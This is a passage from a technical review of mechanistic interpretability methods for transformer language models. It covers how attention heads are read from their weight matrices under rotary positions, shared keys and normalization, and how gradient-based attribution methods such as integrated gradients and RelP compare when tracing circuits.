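How much the streams differ seems to depend more on training than on design. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) added two or four streams to ModernBERT, an existing text encoder, and trained it to search documents both by exact words and by meaning. The streams stayed highly similar throughout the network when both objectives used all of them, but when each objective had its own streams, the two groups diverged in the last layers. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had no such assignment, the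 average cosine similarity between streams after the first block was about 0.4.

Researchers have started to apply the logit lens to each stream separately. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) did this in models that gained extra streams during fine-tuning, and also switched off one stream at a time on tasks such as naming a country's capital. It found little evidence of a dominant stream. The stream that mattered most depended on the prompt, so a label such as "the grammar stream" would need testing on many kinds of text.

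Newer designs differ in how they use multiple streams. According to Zhao and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams with identity mixing, which makes each stream an exact running sum of weighted layer outputs. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next combines four branches through gates that depend on the data, so the derivation for DeepSeek-V4 does not directly apply to it.

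## Explaining attention heads by fixed weight matrices

In very small models, researchers could explain most of what an attention head does from two matrices calculated from its weights, without running the model on any text. This works only if a head compares two tokens by the same rule wherever they are in the text, which isn't true of most current models.

### A matching matrix and a copying matrix

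Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with at most two layers, all of them attention layers. Their equations also leave out normalization and biases. In such a model, a head's four weight matrices act only through two products:

    M = W_Qᵀ W_K,    C = W_O W_V

M is the matching matrix, also called the "QK" matrix. The score that position i gives to position j is x_i · (M x_j), apart from a constant factor. C is the copying matrix, also called the "OV" matrix, which turns x_j into what the head passes on. Multiplying W_Q by an invertible matrix and adjusting W_K to compensate changes neither M nor the head's behaviour.

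In a one-layer model, the vectors x_i and x_j come directly from the tokens, so M and C expand into tables with an entry for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. By one summary of these tables, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mostly copied, meaning that when they attended to a token, they made that token more likely to come next.

The tables also explained some mistakes. Suppose a head attending to "keep" makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". It must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in", because its matching matrix only relates "keep" to "in" and "at", and its copying matrix only relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay", so neither matrix contains the three-word combination.

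### How an induction head works

In two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that continue a repeated phrase, which they named induction heads. Take a text that contains "blue heron" and later "blue" again:

1. At "heron", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies information about "blue" into the stream there.
2. At the second "blue", the induction head in the second layer looks for a position that follows an earlier "blue". The information at "heron" matches.
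3. The induction head attends to "heron", and its copying matrix makes "heron" more likely as the next token.

The weights show how the two heads fit together. If C_prev is the copying matrix of the previous-token head, that head writes C_prev x_{j−1} at position j. The induction head's score therefore includes the term

    x_i · (M C_prev x_{j−1})

which is large when the current token equals the token before position j. The theory predicts that M C_prev matches tokens with themselves and that the induction head's own C copies them. All the induction heads in the two-layer model passed both tests, which used the signs of the matrices' eigenvalues. They also continued repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are no help.

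The simplest version of the mechanism was not quite complete even there. A bug in the team's software had hidden some connections between heads, and the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### What attention-only models leave out

Elhage and colleagues called the absence of MLP layers a major weakness of their work. These layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer and about 81% of each block's parameters in the smallest Llama 3 model, which has three matrices per MLP layer and shares keys and values between heads.

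An MLP neuron that is active only when the stream contains both "keep" and "at" can favour "bay" without also favouring it after "in", which two fixed matrices cannot do. In a full model, MLP layers also alter the vectors that later heads read, including those an induction head compares. These layers are nonlinear, so they cannot be multiplied into the matching matrix, and the product M C_prev describes only the direct route from one head to the other.

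Even the exact part of the framework depends on the model having no MLP layers. If a researcher records the attention weights and holds them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the tokens in an attention-only model, but not in a model with MLP layers.

### Rotary positions

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token vector, so position is part of x, and one fixed M covers both position and content. In a model with rotary positions, the matching matrix itself depends on the distance Δ between the two tokens:

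    M(Δ) = W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K

R(Δ) rotates the entries of a query or key in pairs, with each pair as a point in a plane. Each pair rotates at its own speed. According to *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024), the fastest pair rotates by 1 radian per token and the slowest, in the standard setting, by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

Suppose a head uses a single plane, and the query and key are both (1, 0), so the two tokens have identical content. Their score is the cosine of the angle between them after rotation:

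| Distance in tokens | 1 radian per token | 0.01 radians per token | 0.0001 radians per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

In the fastest plane, a perfect match at distance 0 becomes an almost perfect mismatch at distance 3. The fixed matrix W_Qᵀ W_K equals M(0), so it gives a value of 1 at every distance. This value is nearly correct for thousands of tokens in the slowest plane.

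A real head's score is the sum of contributions from many planes. If a slow plane contributes 4 at distance 0 and the fastest contributes 1, the total falls only from 5 to 3.01 at distance 3. In Llama 3, each head has 64 planes, the slowest of which turn at about 1/500,000 of a radian per token. Over 1,000 tokens, 30 of the 64 turn by less than one radian, so a head that relies on them matches content by nearly the same rule throughout a passage of that length.

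Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B relies mostly on slow planes. They measured the average length of the query and key in each plane, which limits how much the plane can contribute to an attention score. The slow planes had the longest vectors in every layer, and results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with this. The exceptions were heads that attend by position. Two heads in Gemma's first layer used the fast planes heavily, one attending to the current token and the other to the previous one.

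The single-plane example shows how a previous-token head can work. If every key is (1, 0) and every query is that vector rotated by one radian, the score at distance Δ is cos(Δ − 1), which rises from 0.54 at distance 0 to 1 at distance 1. The score climbs back to 0.96 at distance 7, but a head that uses several planes rotating at different speeds can make them all peak together only at distance 1. M(0) alone shows a moderate match between tokens and no sign that the head attends to the previous token.

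Even the slowest plane rotates over long contexts. In the standard setting, it would make about two full turns over Llama 3's context of 128,000 tokens, which may explain why Llama 3's developers slowed the rotation. Barbero and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter models with no rotation in the slowest quarter of the planes. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 4.44, compared with 4.46 for ordinary rotary positions, so using a fixed rule in those planes did not worsen perplexity. Some released models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Pythia, also leave some query and key entries unrotated. Pythia rotates only a quarter of each query and key. For the unrotated entries, distance does not change the matching matrix.

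The copying matrix does not have this problem. *RoVE* (2026) describes how ordinary rotary positions leave a head with one fixed copying matrix, then introduces a design that also rotates the values. In a model with that design, what a head passes on would also depend on distance.

### Weight analysis that includes the rotation

Since M(Δ) comes from the weights, researchers can calculate how much it changes with distance. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, does this with a single number per head:

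    ρ = average over Δ of |M(Δ) − M(0)|² / |M(0)|²

The bars stand for the size of a matrix, and the average is over distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. A head with ρ = 0 gives the same score at all these distances. If W_Q and W_K only copied two entries of the stream into the fastest plane, ρ would be about 2.

Bento compared ρ with an induction score measured on repeated random tokens. The last column shows how far up the ranking by ρ one has to go to include the ten strongest induction heads.

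| Model | Correlation of ρ with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

This fits how induction heads work, because the phrase a head repeats may be ten tokens back or a thousand, so the head needs a matching rule that changes little with distance. Explaining an induction head by a fixed matrix is therefore safer than explaining most other heads this way. It is less clear how safe it is, because these results only rank the heads, and a head with a lower ρ than its neighbours can still vary noticeably. ρ also counts every direction in the matrix equally, including directions that real text may never use.

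The fixed-weight explanation holds up less well for the previous-token head, the other half of the mechanism. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) uses the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues of each head's M(0) to measure how strongly the matrix rotates vectors rather than stretching them. In GPT-2, OPT, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, which don't use rotary position embeddings, the five strongest previous-token heads rank low on this measure, with medians between the 14th and 26th percentiles. In two Pythia models and Llama 3 8B, which do, the medians are between the 79th and 89th. A researcher who relied on the pattern from GPT-2 to find previous-token heads in Llama would search the wrong end of the ranking.

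Li also tested what M(0) leaves out. The score in each plane has a cosine part and a sine part, and since the sine of 0 is 0, M(0) contains only the cosine part. In the single-plane example,

    cos(Δ − 1) = 0.54 cos(Δ) + 0.84 sin(Δ)

Without the sine part, the score is highest at distance 0, and the head no longer prefers the previous token. Li removed the sine part from one head at a time and measured the loss on repeated sequences. In each model, the head with the largest effect ranked first or second for attending to the previous token. Removing the sine part from that head raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia 410M, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia 1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama 3 8B. For at least 92% of heads, the loss changed by less than 0.01.

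The abstract overstates the effect when it describes this as eliminating induction. Guessing among 50,000 equally likely tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so the models could still continue most of the repeated sequences. Other previous-token heads probably contributed to induction.

In a further experiment, Li trained two-layer attention-only models with a penalty that forced M(0) to be symmetric, so that swapping the two tokens would not change the score. With rotary positions, previous-token heads still formed and attended by position just as they did without the penalty, so the directional information was entirely in the part that M(0) omits.

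Connections between heads are easier to read from the weights. Li compared what each earlier head writes with what an induction head's matching matrix responds to. For all three induction heads tested in Pythia 410M, the known previous-token head fit best among the 128 to 176 earlier heads, as the 2021 account predicts. But Pythia is an easy case because its keys are mostly unrotated.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) correct for the rotation differently. They leave W_Qᵀ W_K fixed and transform the vectors that enter it according to each token's position. The scores are exact as long as the columns of the query and key matrices meet an independence condition, which they checked for their models. Each head then needs only one matrix decomposition instead of one for every distance. But because the transformation depends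 on position, a fixed direction in the matrix corresponds to different directions in the residual stream at different positions.

The method splits the matrix into paired query and key directions and finds which earlier components write along the pairs that matter for a given prompt. A language model then describes each resulting signal from example texts. In a statistical test against random texts, the descriptions fitted 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. This comparison does not show that rotary positions caused the decline, because the three models also differ in size, training data, normalization and MLP design.

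The evidence so far shows that M(0) can be misleading about heads that attend by position, and that an exact alternative is available. Neither Li nor Bento identifies a published conclusion that was overturned by accounting for the rotation.

### Shared keys

Llama 3 8B has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Each still has its own query matrix:

    M_h = W_Q,hᵀ W_K,g

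Here g is the group that head h belongs to. The four heads in a group can compute different queries, but they all compare them with the same 128-dimensional key for each token. They also share W_V, so on the value side they differ only in how W_O maps the result into the residual stream.

The formula for a single head is as exact as before, but the heads are no longer independent evidence. Li found that between 55% and 79% of the variance in the measurements on Llama's heads was between groups, so a correlation across 1,024 heads has fewer than 1,024 independent cases. If a researcher edits W_K to stop one induction head from finding its match, the three other heads that share W_K also receive the altered keys.

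DeepSeek-V4 goes further. It shares one set of keys across all heads and also uses them as the values. Elhage and colleagues treated where a head attends and what it copies as separable because W_K and W_V were separate matrices. When one matrix serves as both, changing what heads match also changes what they can copy.

### Normalized queries and keys

With QK-norm, the model rescales each query and key before comparing them. Leaving out rotation and the learned gains, the score is proportional to

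    x_i · (M x_j) / (RMS(W_Q x_i) RMS(W_K x_j))

The query's scale is the same for every position j, so dividing by it makes attention sharper or flatter without changing the order of the scores. Dividing by the key's scale can change the order, because that scale differs from token to token. For example, with the query (1, 0) and the keys (2, 0) and (3, 4), the matching matrix alone gives scores of 2 and 3. After normalization, the keys become (1.41, 0) and (0.85, 1.13), and the first has the higher score.

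The numerator is still a fixed matrix, apart from the rotation, and it gives the right sign for every score. It no longer shows which token a head will attend to most, unless the keys are all about the same size. The score is also no longer a sum of contributions from earlier components, because anything that enlarges a key reduces the effect of everything else in it. The final normalization causes the same problem for logits. In both cases, recording the scales during a run solves the problem, but only for the text in that run.

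### Attention that skips or merges tokens

Some designs never compare certain pairs of tokens. Gemma 3's local layers attend only within a recent window, so an induction head there cannot continue a phrase from further back, even if its weight matrix would match the tokens strongly. The Gated DeltaNet layers in the Qwen3.5 design have no attention scores of this kind, so they have no matching matrix to analyze.

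DeepSeek-V4 merges the keys of neighbouring tokens. Suppose the merge were a plain average of four keys. If one token would score 4 by itself and the other three would score 0, the merged entry would score 1. A group with one strong match could therefore score lower than a group of four mediocre matches. The head would also copy a mixture of the four tokens, whereas the induction mechanism needs to copy exactly the one that came next. The model may have learned weights that avoid these problems, or it may do its exact copying elsewhere. The matching matrix can't show whether either is true, because it describes pairs of tokens, while the model compares a token with a merged entry.

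### Whether the same heads appear in newer models

Induction heads also occur outside attention-only models. Bento and Li found them in models with MLP layers, rotary positions and, in Llama 3 8B, shared keys and RMSNorm. The heads formed at the same stage of training in Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. In both models, the eventual previous-token head's attention to the previous token jumped from 0.37 to 0.95 between steps 512 and 1,000, and induction followed within the same period.

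However, induction heads may work differently in different designs. Elhage and colleagues point out that models with position vectors in the residual stream can form an induction head in a second way. One head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and a later head then attends to the position after it. Rotary models have no position vectors in the stream, so they can't form induction heads this way. A mechanism traced in GPT-2 therefore needs checking in Llama, even when both models have heads with high induction scores.

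*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) zeroed the output of all induction heads while models predicted patterned sequences of synthetic tokens. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect. The study also used Qwen2.5 1.5B on ordinary sentences.

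Induction heads matter less than people thought for another task, few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several worked examples and the model has to apply the same task to a new case. The case for induction heads came largely from Olsson and colleagues' 2022 study of small models, including attention-only models with one to three layers. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a summary of the task, in twelve models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families.

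Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by each score had none in common, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than about 90% of all heads, so ablating many induction heads could easily remove some function-vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads in place still reduced accuracy severely.

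This finding revises a well-known conclusion, but changes in model design did not cause the revision. GPT-2 and Pythia were among the models where the older conclusion failed, so it would have needed correcting even if the architecture had stayed the same. The main reason was that Olsson and colleagues had used a different measure, comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. By that measure, induction heads still mattered more in most of the larger models. The other two reasons were the overlap between head types and the small size of the early models. In Pythia 70M, the two types had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

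None of the models in these comparisons normalizes queries and keys or merges the keys of neighbouring tokens. Separate experiments are needed to determine whether induction and function-vector heads take the same form in Qwen3 or DeepSeek-V4.

### Heads across training runs

Even two models of the same design can end up with different attention heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 configurations of GPT-2-style models from different random starts, with 50 runs for most configurations and five for the largest, which had 124 million parameters. For each head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention weights, measured by cosine similarity over 100 prompts.

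In an eight-layer model, the average best match was close to 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models had less stable middle layers, and longer prompts lowered the similarity. Training with AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step, made heads more stable in deeper models with almost no increase in perplexity. Unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions in later layers than in early ones, although the correlations were small.

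A cosine of 0.70 probably overstates the agreement. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine between two heads cannot fall below zero, and two heads that both put most of their weight on the first token will have a high cosine even if the rest of their attention differs. Choosing the best of eight or more candidates raises the figure further.

The residual stream was more consistent between runs than the heads, though Bali and colleagues had to use a different similarity measure for it. Different sets of heads can apparently produce similar streams. A statement about a numbered head, such as a backup head in GPT-2 Small, therefore describes one trained model. Claims about types of heads are more likely to hold for other models, but the study did not test them directly and included no models with rotary positions, gated MLP layers or shared keys.

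### Attention sinks

One feature of attention is misleading in older models and may be easier to interpret in newer designs. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere. Elhage and colleagues noticed that induction heads attend to the first token when they find no earlier match. Researchers now call a token that collects attention this way an attention sink.

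A plot of raw attention weights can make the first token look important when the head is idle. Elhage and colleagues recommended multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at that position, which tends to be small at the positions idle heads attend to. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and its value vector has length 0.1, the product is 0.09. If another token has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5, the product is 0.5, so that token contributes more than five times as much.

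The first token also has an unusually long vector in the residual stream. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium, its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, nearly ten times the length of other tokens' vectors. In the version without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. Most of the sinks remained even without the long vector. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%.

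So the long vector is at most part of the cause. Even the ten-point drop may not be due entirely to the missing LayerNorm, because Baroni and colleagues compared the altered model with the original rather than with the fine-tuned control.

Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that gated attention reduces sinks further. Their design multiplies a head's output by a gate calculated from the current token, so a head can write almost nothing without resting its attention on the first token. Raw attention weights in such a model should be a better guide to what the head uses. But if the gate acts on each entry separately, the copying matrix becomes

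    C(x_i) = W_O diag(gate(x_i)) W_V

and what a head copies from a token now depends on the token it is writing to. The gate makes the attention pattern easier to trust and takes away the fixed copying matrix, which rotary positions had left intact.

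## Attributing an output to its causes with gradients

Removing neurons one at a time is slow, so researchers often estimate their effects from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it. In a ReLU network without biases, these products add up exactly to the output, so each neuron has a definite share of it. In networks with gates or normalization, the products no longer add up to the output.

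### Why the shares add up in a ReLU network

Let f be the output, such as a logit, and let x be the activations of one layer. The share of activation x_i is

    share_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

Take a small network with two ReLU neurons:

    f(x) = 2 ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − ReLU(x_1 − x_2)

At x = (3, 1) the output is 2 × 4 − 2, or 6. The derivatives are 1 and 3, so the shares are 3 × 1 and 1 × 3, which add up to 6.

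The total is right because doubling the input doubles the output. Every pre-activation doubles, no neuron switches on or off, and f becomes 12. More generally, suppose that multiplying x by a positive number α multiplies f by α^k. Differentiating with respect to α and then setting α to 1 gives a result known as Euler's theorem:

    Σ_i x_i × ∂f/∂x_i = k × f(x)

For a ReLU network without biases, k is 1. With biases, the shares add up to less or more than the output, because part of the output doesn't come from x. For example, ReLU(x + 1) is 4 at x = 3, but x's share is 3. GELU networks such as GPT-2 satisfy the rule only approximately, even without biases.

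### Where the sum breaks

A gated neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on x. If we ignore SiLU, its activation is g × u, where g is the gate vector's dot product with x and u is the linear input. Doubling x quadruples this product, so k is 2 and the shares add up to 2gu, twice the true value. The dot product of a query and a key has the same problem. In an example from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15. Their product is 180, but gradient times input gives 360.

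Each gated layer doubles the share attributed to any contribution that passes through it. A contribution that reaches the output directly therefore counts once, while one that passes through three gated layers counts eight times. This overstates the importance of components whose influence runs through many gated layers, and it can change the order in which components rank.

RMSNorm causes the opposite error. Doubling x leaves its output unchanged, so k is 0 and the shares add up to zero, whatever the logit. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and the logit is the first entry of the normalized stream:

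    logit:                    3 / √12.5 = 0.849
    share of first entry:     3 × 0.1810 = 0.543
    share of second entry:    4 × (−0.1358) = −0.543

The derivatives are correct, because a larger second entry lengthens the stream and so lowers the logit. But the shares can't be read as dividing the logit between the two entries.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved the corresponding result for LayerNorm. Implementations add a tiny constant ε to the variance, so a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the total attribution survives. With an ε of 0.00001 and a variance of 1, that is about one part in 100,000. In a transformer they trained to recognize handwritten digits, the totals were almost anticorrelated with the model's actual output.

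### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed a repair in 2017. Instead of using the gradient at x alone, integrated gradients averages it along a straight line from a baseline x′ to x:

    share_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

The shares that integrated gradients assigns to the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. For the product g × u with a baseline of zero, the gradient at αx is α times the gradient at x. Since the average of α between 0 and 1 is ½, using the average gradient instead of the gradient at x reduces the total from 2gu to gu.

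A zero baseline still works poorly with normalization. Along the line from zero to (3, 4), the normalized vector is almost constant except very close to zero, where nearly all of the logit's change occurs. With an ε of 0.00001, ten evenly spaced steps from α = 0.1 to α = 1 give a total of about 0.0001 instead of 0.849. A baseline taken from a similar prompt avoids this problem because the vectors at both ends of the line then have ordinary lengths.

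The method was designed for a network's inputs, but researchers have adapted it to internal activations in several ways. Arora and colleagues distinguish versions that move the input along the line from versions that move the activation itself, as if it were an input, and point out that these adaptations may not keep the original method's guarantees. All of them require a backward pass for every step.

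### RelP: freezing some factors and halving others

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, need only one backward pass. Their method, short for relevance patching, runs the model normally and changes only how the gradient flows back. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output back through a network and divides it up at each layer. The rules for a model like Llama are:

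| Operation | Normal calculation | Change in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | x / RMS(x) | Treat RMS(x) as a constant |
| SiLU | g × σ(g) | Treat σ(g) as a constant |
| Attention | Σ_j a_ij v_j | Treat the weights a_ij as constants |
| Product in a gated neuron | SiLU(g) × u | Halve the gradient |

With the constants in place, normalization, SiLU and attention all have k = 1. The product still has k = 2, so RelP divides its gradient by two (the half rule). Arora and colleagues prove that the shares then add up through each layer as they do in the ReLU network.

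Not every use of RelP includes all four rules. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method at the same time, froze the attention weights. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list that rule but left it out of their own experiments.

### One neuron under each method

Suppose a SwiGLU neuron has g = 3 and u = 2, so its activation is 2.858 × 2, or 5.72. An earlier component A supplies all of g, and another component B supplies all of u. The table shows how much of the activation is attributed to each, using a baseline of zero. Figures are rounded.

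| Method | Share of A | Share of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 6.53 | 5.72 | 12.24 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 3.13 | 2.58 | 5.72 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 3.46 | 2.87 | 6.33 |
| Frozen SiLU factor, no halving | 5.72 | 5.72 | 11.43 |
| RelP | 2.86 | 2.86 | 5.72 |

The plain gradient gives slightly more than twice the activation because SiLU's slope at 3 is a little greater than the frozen factor of 0.953. Integrated gradients is exact in principle, but with ten steps, spaced as in the formula Arora and colleagues use, its result is 11% too high.

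Exact integrated gradients and RelP both reach the right total but divide it differently, so an attribution that adds up is not the only one possible. Adding up also doesn't mean that an attribution predicts what happens when a component is removed. Removing A sets g to 0 and lowers the activation by the full 5.72, and removing B lowers it by the same amount. Freezing the SiLU factor without halving gives both effects exactly, even though its total is twice the activation. When two factors multiply, no method can both divide the product between them and give the effect of removing each one.

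### Subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

The choice of method affected the widely held belief that neurons are poor units for tracing circuits. Part of the support for that belief came from comparing circuits made of sparse autoencoder features with circuits made of neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) made this comparison for the task of matching a verb to its subject, and fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the behaviour. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the comparison in Pythia-70M, about 100 features again accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half.

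Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the same benchmark, which has four kinds of sentence. One kind puts a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured the difference between the two verbs' logits. For each kind, they ranked the candidate units using 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and tested the result on 40 other pairs. A circuit consists of the units with the highest attribution, and the same unit at two token positions counts as two units.

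They evaluated every circuit on the real model. Let m be the average logit difference, and let "nothing" mean that all candidate units have their average values:

    faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

The "circuit only" measurement sets every candidate unit outside the circuit to its average value. For example, if the logit difference is 4.5 in the whole model, 0.5 with everything averaged and 4.1 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula but averages the units in the circuit and leaves the others unchanged. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the units outside it cannot perform the task.

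Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients with ten steps and changed only which values they treated as neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector. They instead used the activations before the output matrix mixes them. At similar faithfulness and completeness, the circuits became about 100 times smaller, even though Llama has 14,336 activations per layer to choose from and only 4,096 output entries.

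Attribution scores for the activations had longer tails than those for the output entries, so fewer units were enough to reach the same total effect. A suggested explanation is that the activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, while no such function acts on the entries of the output vector. Each entry also combines contributions from all the neurons in the layer. The highest-scoring activations were spread over the model's depth, while the highest-scoring output entries were mostly in the last two layers.

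Measuring activations narrowed the gap between neurons and autoencoder features, and replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed it. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also slightly improved the results for autoencoders trained on MLP outputs.

Most of the old difference came from measuring in the wrong place, and the rest came from the attribution method. This fits the Pythia-70M result, where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP and still needed many more neurons than features. Output entries would be a poor choice in a ReLU model too, and integrated gradients already corrects the double counting of products, so neither error came mainly from treating a gated model like a ReLU model. Arora and colleagues did not test the four RelP rules separately, so it is unclear which of them made the difference.

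### How far the result extends

The 200 neurons control the choice between a singular and a plural verb, but the model needs more than these neurons to produce the sentence. The averages come from sentences with the same template, so the units outside the circuit still supply whatever those sentences have in common. A list of neurons also leaves out the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb.

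Within those limits, the neurons are interpretable. Arora and colleagues read the descriptions of the neurons in a 500-node circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase. At the subject and the preposition, the neurons were generally in the middle layers and tracked whether the noun was singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, they were in very late layers and tracked the form of the verb.

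The ranking also holds without matched pairs. When the researchers gave the attribution methods only the original sentences and used zero as the baseline, activations still produced much smaller circuits than the other places they measured, and RelP needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. In Gemma 2 2B, measuring activations instead of outputs again made circuits about 100 times smaller, and the pattern was the same in Gemma 2 9B.

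A model can have sparse circuits without gated layers, although Arora and colleagues speculate that gates let a model pack in more features while staying sparse. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used RelP on Pythia 1B, which has about 131,000 plain GELU neurons. Eighteen neurons and one attention head captured the main route for subject–verb agreement. The circuit also worked on other sentence types and on examples from Wikipedia. In most of the models they followed, the number of neurons needed fell after the model had learned the task.

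On larger components, RelP has no clear advantage. Arora and colleagues ran it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers. The benchmark measures how far a circuit's behaviour departs from the model's, so lower scores are better. On Llama 3.1, RelP and ordinary attribution patching, which needs the same amount of compute, both averaged 0.08 over five tasks. Each did better on two tasks, and they tied on the other. The paper's main text overstates this result by calling RelP the best-performing method on the benchmark.

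Shabalin and Piotrowski also say only that neuron circuits match learned features "in some settings". They used RelP to build attribution graphs, which show how units influence one another and the output. They scored each graph by how much of the influence on the output its units accounted for. With 10 to 100 active units per token, neurons scored lower than Google's Gemma Scope transcoders but at least as high as the other transcoder family they tested. The old claim that neuron circuits must be much larger than feature circuits is wrong for subject–verb agreement in these models. It is still unclear whether neurons work as well as learned features for every task.

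### Attribution patching in GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between two prompts' activations instead of by the activation itself. Researchers had long blamed normalization for attribution patching's errors. Neel Nanda, who introduced the method, called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". The versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm let researchers test this explanation directly.

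Baroni and colleagues used 480 prompts in which the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They copied the residual stream before each block from one prompt to another, measured the actual effect, and compared it with the gradient's estimate. They chose the residual stream because attribution patching is known to be especially inaccurate there. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the total for the model without LayerNorm from the total for the fine-tuned control, so a positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm had helped. The average difference was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so removing LayerNorm did not improve the estimates. They suspect that other nonlinear parts of the network cause the errors.

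The test covers one task in GPT-2 Small, but it rules out normalization as the main cause there. It seems at first to conflict with older results from Ali and colleagues, who revealed words to a film-review classifier in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly the model became confident in its answer. The score was 0.847 with plain gradients, 0.855 with frozen attention weights, 0.907 with frozen normalization and 0.908 with both frozen, so nearly all of the gain came from freezing normalization.

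The baseline may explain the difference. Gradient times input compares each activation with zero, and with that baseline the attributions to a normalization layer's inputs sum to almost zero. Attribution patching compares two similar prompts, so this cancellation need not occur.

The GPT-2 result is more puzzling because RelP does improve attribution patching in that model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues calculated how well each estimate correlated with real activation patching on 100 prompts of the same kind. "Plain" in the table means ordinary attribution patching.

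| Model | Residual stream, plain | Residual stream, RelP | MLP outputs, plain | MLP outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.695 | 0.874 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.684 | 0.922 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |

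In GPT-2, RelP froze only the normalization scale and the GELU factor, so if normalization is not the problem, the improvement probably comes from freezing the GELU factor. This is tentative, because removing LayerNorm also changes the real effects that the gradient is used to predict. Applying the GELU rule alone, in GPT-2 with and without LayerNorm, would settle the question.

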